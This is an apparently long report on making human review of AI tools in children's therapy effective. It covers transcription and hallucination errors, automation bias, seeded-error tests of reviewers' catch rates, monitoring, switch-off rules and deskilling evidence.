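The clinic first asks which treatment decision the recording would inform, and finds that nobody plans to use it to change the girl's care. The recording would save the therapist time, which is still a respectable reason to make it. If the software saved ten minutes on each of 25 sessions a week, the therapist would gain about four hours, enough to see several more children. But the girl would bear the risks of the recording, and most of the benefit would go to other children.

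The note would also probably be poor, because play therapy consists largely of moments that can't be understood from audio alone. If the girl shuts the father lion in a drawer without a word, the audio contains only the sound of a drawer. Lai and colleagues removed dialogues about toys and storybooks from their dataset because a model working from text can't tell what the speakers are referring to.

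Speech recognition adds errors of its own. The Korean speech model often missed children's errors even when they were naming pictures, and a six-year-old doing a lion's voice is harder to understand. Koenecke and colleagues, in *Careless Whisper* (2024), found that OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of transcripts, more often for people whose speech contained long pauses. A child absorbed in play can be silent for minutes, which could make such inventions more likely, although newer software may produce fewer of them.

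Turning a transcript into a note brings further mistakes. Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, had clinicians check 12,999 sentences of AI-written medical notes. About 1.5% of the sentences contained invented material, and the notes omitted about 3.5% of what was in the transcripts. At that rate of invention, roughly a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one invented detail. People mostly mean what they say in medical consultations, but in play therapy a girl speaking as a lion might shout "Daddy hit me", and the software might write that she reported being hit by her father. The therapist would need to take the lion's words seriously, but a note that presents them as the girl's own statement could do great harm in a custody case.

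The therapist can collect much less data by dictating a two-minute summary after the girl leaves, which the software turns into a note. The software then has to recognise only one adult voice, and the therapist can say that it was the lion who spoke. The therapist will forget some details and still has to check the draft, but she keeps most of the time that recording the session would save. In Illinois, the rule on recorded sessions would probably not apply, because nobody has recorded the session. The clinic would still need a contract that protects the girl's health information and forbids the supplier to train on it.

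If the clinic has a good reason to record some sessions, such as supervising a trainee, the therapist should first find out which parent has the legal authority to consent, since the girl's parents are separating. She can then show the girl the recorder and tell her, "This keeps the sounds from our game so that my teacher can help me. You can turn it off, and we'll still play." The clinic should delete the audio as soon as the supervisor has listened to it. If the girl whispers to the lion that the machine mustn't hear, the therapist should switch it off.

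## Setting up a review that catches errors

If the play therapist dictates a summary after the girl leaves, she still has to check the note the software writes from it. Her signature proves she approved the note, but not that she could have found a mistake in it. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a scoping review, likewise notes that a required signature documents a checkpoint but doesn't by itself demonstrate effective oversight.

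The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them (BMJ, 2026). Most clinics will therefore have a reviewer, and the number of errors she catches will depend largely on what the clinic gives her to work with.

### What a reviewer needs

In a 2026 paper summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen name four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. A child's therapist also needs information that the system did not select.

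The supervisor who kept the boy at 20 hours of ABA a week read only notes that software had drafted. A reviewer in her position should have at least one source that the software didn't help produce, such as a phone call to the boy's mother. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to risk after seeing a risk score. People tend not to notice when an algorithm shifts their attention this way.

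Clinicians are often short of time even without AI. For *Understanding end-user contexts and identifying design preferences* (Emovon, Driggers-Jones and colleagues, 2026), researchers watched eight clinicians carry out check-ups on children aged 18 to 24 months, in sessions of 25 to 30 minutes. The clinicians said discussing autism screening results was often lengthy and hard to fit in. An AI risk score would give them one more result to check and explain in the same session.

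The reviewer also has to be competent to make the decision herself. A speech therapist who has never treated stuttering can correct the spelling in a stuttering plan, but she can't tell whether the plan suits the child. She should also know what mistakes the AI product usually makes.

Finally, the therapist must be able to refuse without being punished, and her refusal must have an effect. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions among nurses and other health workers. In one, a nurse described a baby's discharge from intensive care that nurses and physicians considered unsafe. Every nurse declined to sign the paperwork, so the nurse manager completed it and the baby went home. In another, a nurse practitioner described a unit where a senior physician had to review every discharge just before the patient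 left, so she always had someone with more authority to take a concern to.

Atiku and colleagues use the term "oversight asymmetry" for cases where a clinic expects someone to check an AI output without giving them the knowledge, time or authority to do it. A serious shortage of any one of these is enough. For example, a therapist with an hour to spare still can't check a progress summary if she has no access to the recordings behind it.

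A clinic can avoid much of this by writing down how the review will work before it starts using a product. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* proposes recording who reviews, when, what information they have, what power they have to reverse a decision, and how they document the result.

### Green's case against relying on human review

Green thinks such conditions are often impossible to meet. He examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict only decisions that an algorithm makes alone, so an agency can avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves everything. Others leave the final decision to a person's discretion. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight, in which the person can override the algorithm, understands how it works and weighs other information.

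Green reads the evidence as showing that people can't reliably oversee algorithms. They follow bad advice and overrule good advice, explanations often don't help, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify. He also points to an old problem in automation, where an agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to find the algorithm's mistakes, which can be harder than making the prediction themselves.

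Green's second criticism is that oversight rules make bad algorithms acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that the score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, all the original worries about its accuracy still apply. A clinic reasons like the court if it admits that its ABA hours model is unproven but uses it anyway because it "only informs" the analyst.

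Green would require an agency to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would have to approve this report before the agency could start using the algorithm. Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, similarly calls human review in health care more a symbolic reassurance than a real protection. One reason Abulibdeh gives is that a single reviewer can miss harm to particular groups. For example, a speech therapist with one bilingual child on her list is unlikely to discover that a program scores all bilingual children too low.

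Much of Green's evidence comes from courts, policing and laboratory experiments, where the person often has little information beyond what the algorithm uses, while a child's own therapist usually has much more. Green answers that if an algorithm leaves out something essential, the agency should add it or stop using the algorithm. A developer could add a question about distress to the hours model, and probably should, but no form can cover everything that matters to a particular family.

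Some reviewers do catch errors. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's mistakes. He accepts that better design could improve oversight but doubts it could remove the problem.

Other critics of human review would give the algorithm more power. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes an opinion article arguing that keeping people in the loop may worsen care, because AI alone could outperform physicians who use it. A venture capitalist and the head of a health technology company are among its writers. EMARKETER also cites a survey in which 99% of physicians wanted physicians to keep the final authority. Both groups have an interest in the answer. Some evidence supports the article's argument. BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans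 still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) acknowledges that AI alone can beat people using the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks, but adds that such tasks don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice. No comparable result exists for decisions about a child's therapy hours.

The law professor W. Nicholson Price II would shift some of the checking away from individual clinicians. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he argues that current oversight relies too heavily on clinicians reviewing each recommendation. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) explains that the FDA or national accreditation laboratories could do part of the checking, and the hospital that buys the product could do another part. This would help small speech therapy practices most, since they can't test a product on hundreds of children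 themselves.

Green's argument is strongest when a clinic buys a doubtful product on the grounds that a therapist will check it. Before buying, the clinic should ask whether it would still want the product if the therapist caught only half of its errors. If not, a review step doesn't make the product safe enough. The argument is weaker when the therapist's review adds facts the software didn't have.

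### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, though that person often had little control over what went wrong. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but here the person protects the system and its makers.

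Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after facial recognition software misidentified him. The companies behind the software blamed the officers who used it. The police chief said, "What failed was a horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The officers did investigate badly, but other people had chosen to give them an unreliable tool.

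Suppose a behaviour analyst's manager gives her five minutes to approve each software-drafted plan, and she signs one that keeps an exhausted child at 30 hours of therapy a week. Her name is on the plan, so the parents will complain about her. The manager who set the time limit and the company that built the software may never hear from them.

The analyst should answer for any check that she had the time and information to make but skipped, and she should refuse to sign a plan that she can't check. The clinic should answer for its choice of product and the time it allows for review, and the supplier should answer for faults that it knew about and didn't disclose. Putting these responsibilities in writing won't change the law on negligence, but the analyst can cite them when she asks for more time.

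She also needs a way to report recurring faults. Atiku and colleagues distinguish authority over one output from authority over the system. A therapist may be free to add a mother's remark to every note that omits it but have no influence over the software that omits such remarks. The clinic should name someone who must answer her reports. How well these arrangements work in practice is unknown, since *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* found no study in its field that evaluated accountability or redress after an AI error.

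### Judging before seeing the advice

The simplest change to a review is to have the therapist record her own judgement before she sees the AI's output. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes a person think before continuing. Green, who is sceptical of most remedies, lists it among the promising ones and cites two experiments in which it improved decisions made with an algorithm. The student teachers who judged first were also harder to mislead.

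People who write down their judgment before seeing the AI's advice tend to defend that judgment, as the dermatologists may have done when they rejected most of the AI's useful corrections. Judging first is therefore best suited to decisions, such as setting weekly therapy hours, where following bad advice is more dangerous than rejecting good advice.

Having therapists record their own judgment before they see the program's output works less well for warnings. A psychologist who has just written that a teenager is doing fine has one more reason to dismiss an alert that she is getting worse. A better prompt would come after the warning and require him to do something before closing it, such as asking the girl how she has slept. Some agencies make staff justify an override in writing or get a supervisor's approval. Green wants researchers to evaluate these measures. The risk is that if a therapist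 can accept advice with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, she will accept more of it on a busy day. Requiring one written sentence for either choice would remove that difference.

AI advice can also arrive during a consultation. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation, physicians got AI suggestions while they were still questioning the patient. The paper concludes that the value of such advice may depend on how it fits into a physician's reasoning as well as on the model, and discusses a signal of over-reliance. In a first meeting with a child, early advice could lead the therapist to stop asking questions too soon. For example, a psychologist who sees "anxiety" on her screen after ten minutes may never ask whether the boy can hear properly.

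### A traffic light for doubtful advice

A reviewer could check more efficiently if she knew which advice to distrust. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a signal for this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of 72 physicians trained in AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three cases.

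The design gave physicians two cues. One was a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests, so that they would not expect perfection. The other was a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. Physicians who saw both cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

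The light came from the average confidence of three language models in the recommendation. The trial plan registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences names them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Only two of the three were therefore independent of the adviser, because GPT-5.1 was also the model giving the advice. If ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests were 80%, the planned rules would work like this:

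| Light | Rule | Example of three ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Average below ChatGPT's usual accuracy | 95, 90 and 40 (average 75) |
| Orange | Average above it but under 100% | 95, 95 and 80 (average 90) |
| Green | All three fully confident | 100, 100 and 100 |

The adviser's own score can change the colour of the light. If Claude and Gemini each gave a recommendation 72 and GPT-5.1, the adviser, gave it 100, the average would be 81 and the light would be orange. With only the two outside models' scores, the average would be 72 and the light would be red.

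Three models are much safer than one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of them approves a wrong recommendation one time in five. If their mistakes are independent, all three will approve the same wrong recommendation 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. Now suppose that one wrong recommendation in ten comes from a gap that all three share. They will all approve those, plus 0.8% of the rest:

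0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 10.7%

Models can miss the same problem because they learned from much the same text. If most writing about ABA assumes that more hours are better, all three may approve an increase in hours. Even very different models can miss the same problem if they all rely on the same incomplete case notes.

The trial probably made the light look better than it would be in a clinic. The researchers inserted the errors on purpose, and other models may spot these more easily than mistakes the advising model makes by itself. Similar models are more likely to repeat an error that GPT-5.1 produces naturally. The trial also tested the two cues together, so it can't show which of them helped.

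Still, this is the most direct evidence that a small change to the screen can improve review. In the same team's earlier trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points, so regaining 7.6 would be useful, although the true gain could be as small as 1.4. A children's clinic could reasonably use such a light to decide what to check first, but it should still check anything marked green.

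### Links back to the raw data

A therapist can check a claim much faster if one click takes her to the evidence for it. In *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling*, Wang, Escamilla and colleagues (2026) describe TheraTrack, a tool they built on this principle. Clients in psychotherapy often keep diaries and mood records between sessions, but their therapists have little time to read them. TheraTrack summarises these entries and links each summary to the originals.

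Fourteen therapists tried the tool in a pilot study. They reported less mental effort, and the links helped them verify the summaries and increased their trust in them. Greater trust is good only if the summaries are accurate. The study was mainly about how therapists used and viewed the tool, so it is weak evidence that links help them catch errors.

Some of the clinicians whose discussions Atiku and colleagues analysed also valued links from a summary to its source. One clinician always read the AI summary of a patient's record, checked it and added what was missing, and estimated that the tool at least halved the time spent. Links help a therapist check what a summary states, such as whether a boy really scored 85%, but they don't help the therapist notice a remark that the summary left out.

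The link also has to end at something a person saw, heard or recorded. If a sentence in a treatment plan links to a session note that the same software drafted, the therapist is checking one AI text against another.

### A planner for stuttering therapy

Sheikh, Marmaroli and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual Speech Therapist*, describe a system that combines several of these ideas to plan therapy for people who stutter. It works in five steps:

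1. The therapist records or uploads a sample of speech, and the software cuts it into short overlapping pieces.
2. One model labels the stuttering in each piece, for example as a repeated sound, a prolonged sound or a block, where the speaker gets stuck. Other software transcribes the words and sounds.
3. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, drafts a therapy plan from the labels and transcripts.
4. A second program based on the same family of models criticises the draft, covering matters such as safety, evidence and missing elements. The first program then revises it. By default this happens twice.
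5. The therapist approves the plan, rejects it or sends it back with comments, and then decides again on the revised version.

A human must approve everything before it reaches the client. The evaluation used 16 recordings of adults aged 20 to 35. One speech therapist, who is also an author of the paper, reviewed all the plans, with a phonetician advising on phonetics.

He found most of the plans clear, but wanted changes to several that the AI critic had already reviewed. In four, he thought the client's fear and avoidance of speaking needed attention before techniques for fluency. Two began with more than five exercises, which he feared might be too many. In one case, the software had labelled filler sounds as prolonged sounds, so the plan concentrated on speech control. After listening to the recording, he thought the speaker might be using the fillers to put off a difficult word.

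The AI critic was poorly placed to find that last error because, unlike the therapist, it could not hear the recording and worked from the same labels as the program that wrote the plan. The detector is also weak on blocks, scoring 32 out of 100 on a measure that accounts for both missed events and false alarms. The software shows the therapist whether its confidence is high, medium or low, but it still produces a plan when its confidence is low.

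The evaluation tested whether one informed therapist found the plans understandable and whether the software changed them when he asked. He knew that AI had written the plans, didn't score them formally and had no human-written plans to compare them with. No client received a plan, and nobody measured how long the reviews took. The evaluation therefore doesn't show that a busy therapist would find the same problems.

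The test shows even less about children. The version tested did not pass the client's details to the language model, so the model had to guess the speaker's age. A wrong guess could change the whole treatment plan. Sheikh and colleagues cite a study that followed children who had started to stutter and found that 65% had recovered by age seven. For some four-year-olds, the best plan may be to wait and check again in a few months.

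### Finding what a fluent note leaves out

A therapist can check each sentence in a draft against what she knows, but this doesn't reveal what is missing. Omissions are even harder to notice when the writing is smooth, because the note seems complete.

One of the Reddit discussions in the study by Atiku and colleagues shows how this happens. A clinician in a rehabilitation unit had received an AI-written discharge summary from another hospital. It was well written and listed the drugs the patient had started, but it left out why the hospital had chosen an unusual combination of painkillers, whether the patient had had a seizure, and whether anyone planned to reduce the dose of an anticonvulsant. The clinician could already see the drugs in the medication record and needed the reasons for them.

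The problem is harder with newborns because much of what people know about them is never written down. In another discussion, a parent described how a physician wanted to remove a baby's feeding tube and the nurses successfully argued for keeping it in one more day. Atiku and colleagues combine the two accounts. If software wrote a discharge summary from notes that left out the nurses' reasoning, a reviewer could confirm every sentence and still not learn why the tube had stayed in. She would have to ask the nurses or parents who knew.

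This argument draws on two separate cases. Atiku and colleagues did not observe any AI-assisted discharge of a newborn and could not verify who had written the posts, and their point about lost reasoning rests mainly on one discussion. But the mechanism is easy to recognise in children's therapy, where what a parent says at the door may matter more than the scores.

A therapist who was in the room can look for omissions by starting from her memory. Before opening the draft note, she takes a minute to write down what the parent said, how the child differed from last time and why she changed anything. Then she looks for those points in the note. After that, she checks what the note says, starting with numbers, quotations and anything about risk.

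The clinic can also ask the supplier for fixed headings that stay visible when they are empty. "Parent's remarks: none recorded" would have alerted the therapist whose draft omitted what the boy's mother said, because the therapist had heard her speak. No trial supports this idea, but it costs almost nothing. A supervisor who was not in the room can't check the note from memory, so she should speak to someone who was there.

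### Reviewing one plan for the boy

Suppose the boy's six-month plan is due. The software proposes raising his ABA from 20 to 25 hours a week, with three goals. His behaviour analyst has 34 minutes scheduled for the review. The times below are invented to illustrate what a careful review involves.

1. **Six minutes: she phones his mother.** She asks how he is before and after sessions. His mother says that he still hides under the bed and has stopped asking to see his cousin.

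2. **Six minutes: she writes down her own plan.** Without opening the draft, she puts down 15 hours, two goals and her reasons. She also notes what would persuade her to choose more hours, such as signs that he enjoys the sessions and uses his new words elsewhere.

3. **Six minutes: she watches two short video clips.** The family has agreed to the filming, and she picks the clips herself, one from the start of a session and one from the end. He answers correctly in both, but in the second he is lying on the floor and looks at the door after every answer.

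4. **Six minutes: she opens the draft and traces the facts behind the 25 hours.** His scores did rise from 60% to 85%, and the link leads to the therapist's tallies. The draft also states that he "tolerates sessions well". That link leads to an earlier note by the same software, the one that left out his mother's remark, so she discards the claim.

5. **Four minutes: she looks for what is missing.** The draft contains nothing about his distress, his sleep or his time with other children. It also sets no condition for reducing the hours.

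6. **Six minutes: she decides.** She keeps two of the proposed goals and replaces the third, naming colours, with asking for a break. She sets 15 hours for six weeks, subject to his parents' agreement, and fixes a date to look again. Then she writes one sentence on why she rejected 25. Her clinic doesn't require a manager's approval to go below the software's figure, and it doesn't count such changes against her.

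She made her decision knowing the fact that the earlier supervisor lacked, but she could still be wrong. The boy might have learned faster with 25 hours, and at the six-week date she can find out whether 15 is too few.

Without the software, she would have spent the same 12 minutes on the phone call and her own judgement, then 48 minutes writing the plan, for a total of 60. The software therefore saves her 26 minutes. If a draft is so poor that she has to write the plan herself after all, she spends 34 + 48 = 82 minutes and loses 22. With a share *p* of drafts like that, the average saving is

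26 − 48p minutes

The therapist saves 14 minutes per plan if a quarter of the drafts need rewriting, but she would be quicker without the software if more than about 54% do.

Her manager may assume that approving a draft takes five minutes and so expect to save 55 minutes per plan, or about 37 hours a year for 40 plans. The real saving is about 17 hours, even if no draft needs rewriting. In the discussions that Atiku and colleagues studied, one participant predicted that administrators would add cases to fill any time saved. If this manager fills all 37 hours with new appointments, the analyst will be about 19 hours short, and she will probably drop the phone calls to parents first. The clinic should schedule the 34 minutes for each plan before it allocates the remaining time.

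## Testing whether the oversight works and keeping it working

Scheduling 34 minutes per plan gives the behaviour analyst time to find errors, but her clinic can't tell from the schedule whether she finds them. The easiest figure to collect is how often she overrides the software, but that doesn't measure how many errors she misses. Suppose she rejects two of 100 proposals, both of them wrong, and approves the other 98. Her review was perfect if those were the only wrong proposals, but if 20 were wrong, 18 mistakes reached children.

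Sánchez adds that staff may rarely override a system because their cases are simple or the workflow gives them no chance to disagree, and may override it often because they are tired of its alerts. He would therefore study override rates only alongside clinical audits. A target for overrides would be worse than no target, since a therapist can meet it by rejecting good proposals.

### Catching wrong advice and rejecting right advice

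To tell a good system from an inattentive reviewer, someone has to know which proposals were wrong. The clinic can then measure the two rates that determine whether review reduces errors:

- catch rate = wrong proposals the therapist rejects or corrects ÷ all wrong proposals
- false rejection rate = right proposals she rejects ÷ all right proposals

The analyst who let 18 mistakes through has a catch rate of 2 ÷ 20, or 10%.

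The clinic also needs the judgement the therapist recorded before seeing the AI's proposal, because these rates don't show whether the proposal changed her mind.

| Her first judgement | Advice | Her final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | She resisted bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The advice corrected her |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |

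When a therapist's first judgement matches the AI's advice, her final decision can't show whether she relied on it, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. For cases where the two differ, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures how often people respond correctly to the advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first judgements that people keep when the advice is wrong, and relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first judgements that they correct when the advice is right. The dermatologists who rated skin lesions would score 86% on self-reliance and 10% on AI reliance.

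In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments, eight of which reported how often people switched to agree with the AI. That figure doesn't distinguish good changes of mind from bad ones. They also warn that people can report high trust in a system just because it agrees with them, so a staff survey can't replace these measurements.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, recorded how 94 student and qualified radiographers judged X-rays for injuries before and after seeing an AI's opinion. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points. Students also changed their minds more often, in about 33% of responses to the AI's diagnosis compared with 19% for qualified staff. The figures are rough because each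 person judged only three examinations, but a clinic with trainees should still calculate the trainees' results separately.

### A round of seeded test cases

In daily work, nobody knows for certain which proposals are wrong. A seeded test case, which is a simulated case with a known system error, solves this problem.

Suppose a clinic gives a speech therapist 80 invented cases, 20 of which contain an error. She catches 9 of the 20 errors and wrongly rejects 3 of the 60 correct proposals. Her catch rate is 45%, nine times her false rejection rate of 5%. If she reviewed a product that is wrong 10% of the time, she would exactly break even, wrongly rejecting as many correct proposals as she caught errors.

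Twenty errors are too few for a precise result. The 95% confidence interval for 9 out of 20 runs from about 23% to 68%, so she may catch fewer than a quarter of errors or more than two-thirds. If the clinic then changes the screen layout and she catches 14 of 20 new errors (70%), the 25-point improvement could still be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +55 percentage points.

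The number of seeded errors needed in each round to tell two catch rates apart is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 sets the usual 95% standard and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 45% and 70%, this is 7.84 × 0.4575 ÷ 0.0625, or about 57. The clinic should therefore plan for about 60 errors before the change and 60 after it. If it only wants to know whether its reviewers fall short of a fixed standard of 70%, about 30 are enough.

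If one case in four contains an error, 60 errors require 240 cases. At four minutes each, that takes 16 hours, or two hours for each of eight therapists. The result describes the clinic as a whole, not any one therapist. It is also a little less certain than the formula indicates, because each therapist's answers tend to be similar. A therapist who works alone would need to pool her results with those of other practices.

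The errors should be ones the product really makes. For speech software, that means wrong sounds marked as correct. For a note-taker, some drafts should omit a parent's remark that appears in the session recording. Weekly hours are harder to test because two good analysts can disagree about them, so the error should be clear, such as a plan based on another child's assessment.

In a small test of this kind in 2025, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care physicians edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one dealt with all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. Four errors per person are too few to judge any individual reliably, but the study shows that staff's opinion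 of AI drafts can be a poor guide to how well they catch the errors.

When a catch rate is low, the clinic should look for the cause before blaming the therapist. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person searches for signs of a problem. A therapist can miss these signs because of a poor screen layout, too little time, fading attention or lack of training. Repeating the test with twice the time would show whether time was the problem.

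### Why planted errors don't belong in real records

If a clinic planted errors in its live system, therapists wouldn't know they were being tested, but any errors they missed would go into children's records. The therapist in the example missed 11 of 20, so 11 false entries would have been recorded. A colleague could act on a false entry before anyone removed it, and a parent could read it. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (2026) recommends an isolated test environment for tools that draft replies to patients, because early testing inside live health records can endanger patients and corrupt data.

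Therapists know when they are in a simulation and may read more carefully than on a busy day. The clinic can partly correct for this by checking real work. Each quarter, a second therapist could take 30 approved proposals at random and judge each one from the original recordings, without seeing her colleague's decisions. If she finds no errors, up to about 10% of approved proposals could still be wrong (3 ÷ 30, a standard approximation). Finding four errors would reveal a problem that the clinic could not have detected from approval rates.

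### What to track in daily use

Therapists review one child at a time, so they can miss a failure that becomes visible only across many children. Sánchez describes a commercial program for predicting sepsis that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

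The clinic should break down errors by age, language, disability and sex. Suppose a speech program wrongly passes 5% of 180 children who speak one language and 20% of 20 bilingual children. The overall error rate is 6.5%, which looks acceptable but hides the higher rate among bilingual children. Because that group is small, its four errors give a confidence interval from about 6% to 44%. A single clinic can therefore suspect a problem but will usually need other clinics' data to confirm it.

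The cause may be what the model learned to predict. In another of Sánchez's examples, an algorithm for allocating extra care used past health spending as a stand-in for illness. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on others who were equally ill, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients. The ABA hours model carries a similar risk because it uses past hours of therapy. If a girl has few past hours because her parents could never get her a place, the model could underestimate how much therapy she needs.

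A clinic can keep 100 recordings with agreed scores, from families who consented to this use, and test every software update on them. Comparing the results for each recording can reveal changes that don't affect the total. For example, the old and new versions could both score 90 recordings correctly if the update corrected six errors but introduced six others. If most of the new errors are on recordings of children with cerebral palsy, the update has made the product worse for them.

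The contract should require the supplier to announce updates in advance. European clinics can't yet rely on the AI Act for this kind of monitoring. According to Sánchez, the Act's duties for most medical devices containing AI, including surveillance after sale, start on 2 August 2028, because an amendment in force since July 2026 adopted the European Commission's proposed delay.

**Review times, complaints and refusals.** A therapist who approves a six-month plan in 40 seconds hasn't had time to check it with the child's parents. A long review time is weaker evidence of a careful check, because the therapist may have left the file open while doing something else. Parents who complain often don't know that software was involved, so staff should note its involvement in the complaint record. Staff should also count how often a child refuses the software, because young children won't fill in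 a complaint form.

The clinic needs a measure of outcomes that doesn't come from the product. Every three months, a speech therapist could listen to each child say 20 words that the game never taught, and ask the parents how the child feels about practice. Since children also improve with age, the clinic should compare these results with those of similar children from before it bought the product.

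All of this covers only software the clinic knows about. Johnson, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians*, surveyed 278 clinicians, including 32 occupational therapists. About 44% used AI every day for administrative or support tasks and 33% for client-facing ones, such as transcribing sessions. The sample was not random, so these shares may be too high. In interviews, some clinicians described unclear workplace rules and colleagues who used AI privately. A manager will learn more about private use by asking without threatening punishment.

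### Rules for narrowing the system's role or switching it off

Before a clinic starts using the AI, it should write down what would make it stop, because once it has paid for a two-year licence it will find reasons to excuse bad results. The thresholds below are examples for the clinic to adapt.

| What happens | What the clinic does |
|---|---|
| A child comes to serious harm, or nearly does, and the software may have contributed | Switches off that function the same day |
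| The supplier changes the product without notice | Has therapists score by hand until the 100 recordings have passed |
| The error rate for one group is twice the rate for other children, in pooled data | Stops using the software's scores for that group |
| Reviewers catch fewer than 12 of 20 seeded errors | Has therapists decide before seeing any proposal, and repeats the test with 60 errors |
| Reviewers catch fewer than half of the 60 | Stops the software from proposing treatment |
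| Staff absence leaves no time for reviews | Suspends proposals until someone can review them |

The 12-of-20 rule leads only to a further test because results from small samples are unreliable. Reviewers who catch 70% of errors would fail it about 11% of the time by chance, and reviewers who catch only 45% would pass it about 13% of the time.

Any therapist should be able to pause an AI function for a child immediately. Restarting it for the whole clinic should require a named person and evidence that the fault is fixed. Children may lose their home practice when a function is off, so the clinic needs a substitute ready, such as printed word lists and a weekly call to parents. It also needs therapists who can still do the work themselves.

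### Whether therapists lose skill

The best-known evidence that AI use erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible growths during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. According to The Hospitalist, each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the fall was larger at centres that started with higher rates.

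The researchers took that last detail as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are affected, but unusually high rates also tend to move back towards the average on their own. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and the patients examined without AI after it became available may have differed from those examined before. HMP Global Learning Network quotes the researchers as concluding only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection without it.

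A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
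|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after using AI differed significantly from its results before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors' unaided performance could therefore drop while they are using AI and recover after they stop.

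The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss, though. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline either, but changes over time could have hidden a loss there too.

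How AI affects trainees' skills depends largely on whether it teaches them or does the task for them. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, a 2026 study of surgical stitching, learners who had practised with AI guidance still outperformed the others when tested without it. *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths* pooled 12 randomised trials and found that AI-assisted training improved surgical and other invasive skills more than traditional teaching did. It found no significant difference for assessment and diagnosis, which are closer to a therapist's work.

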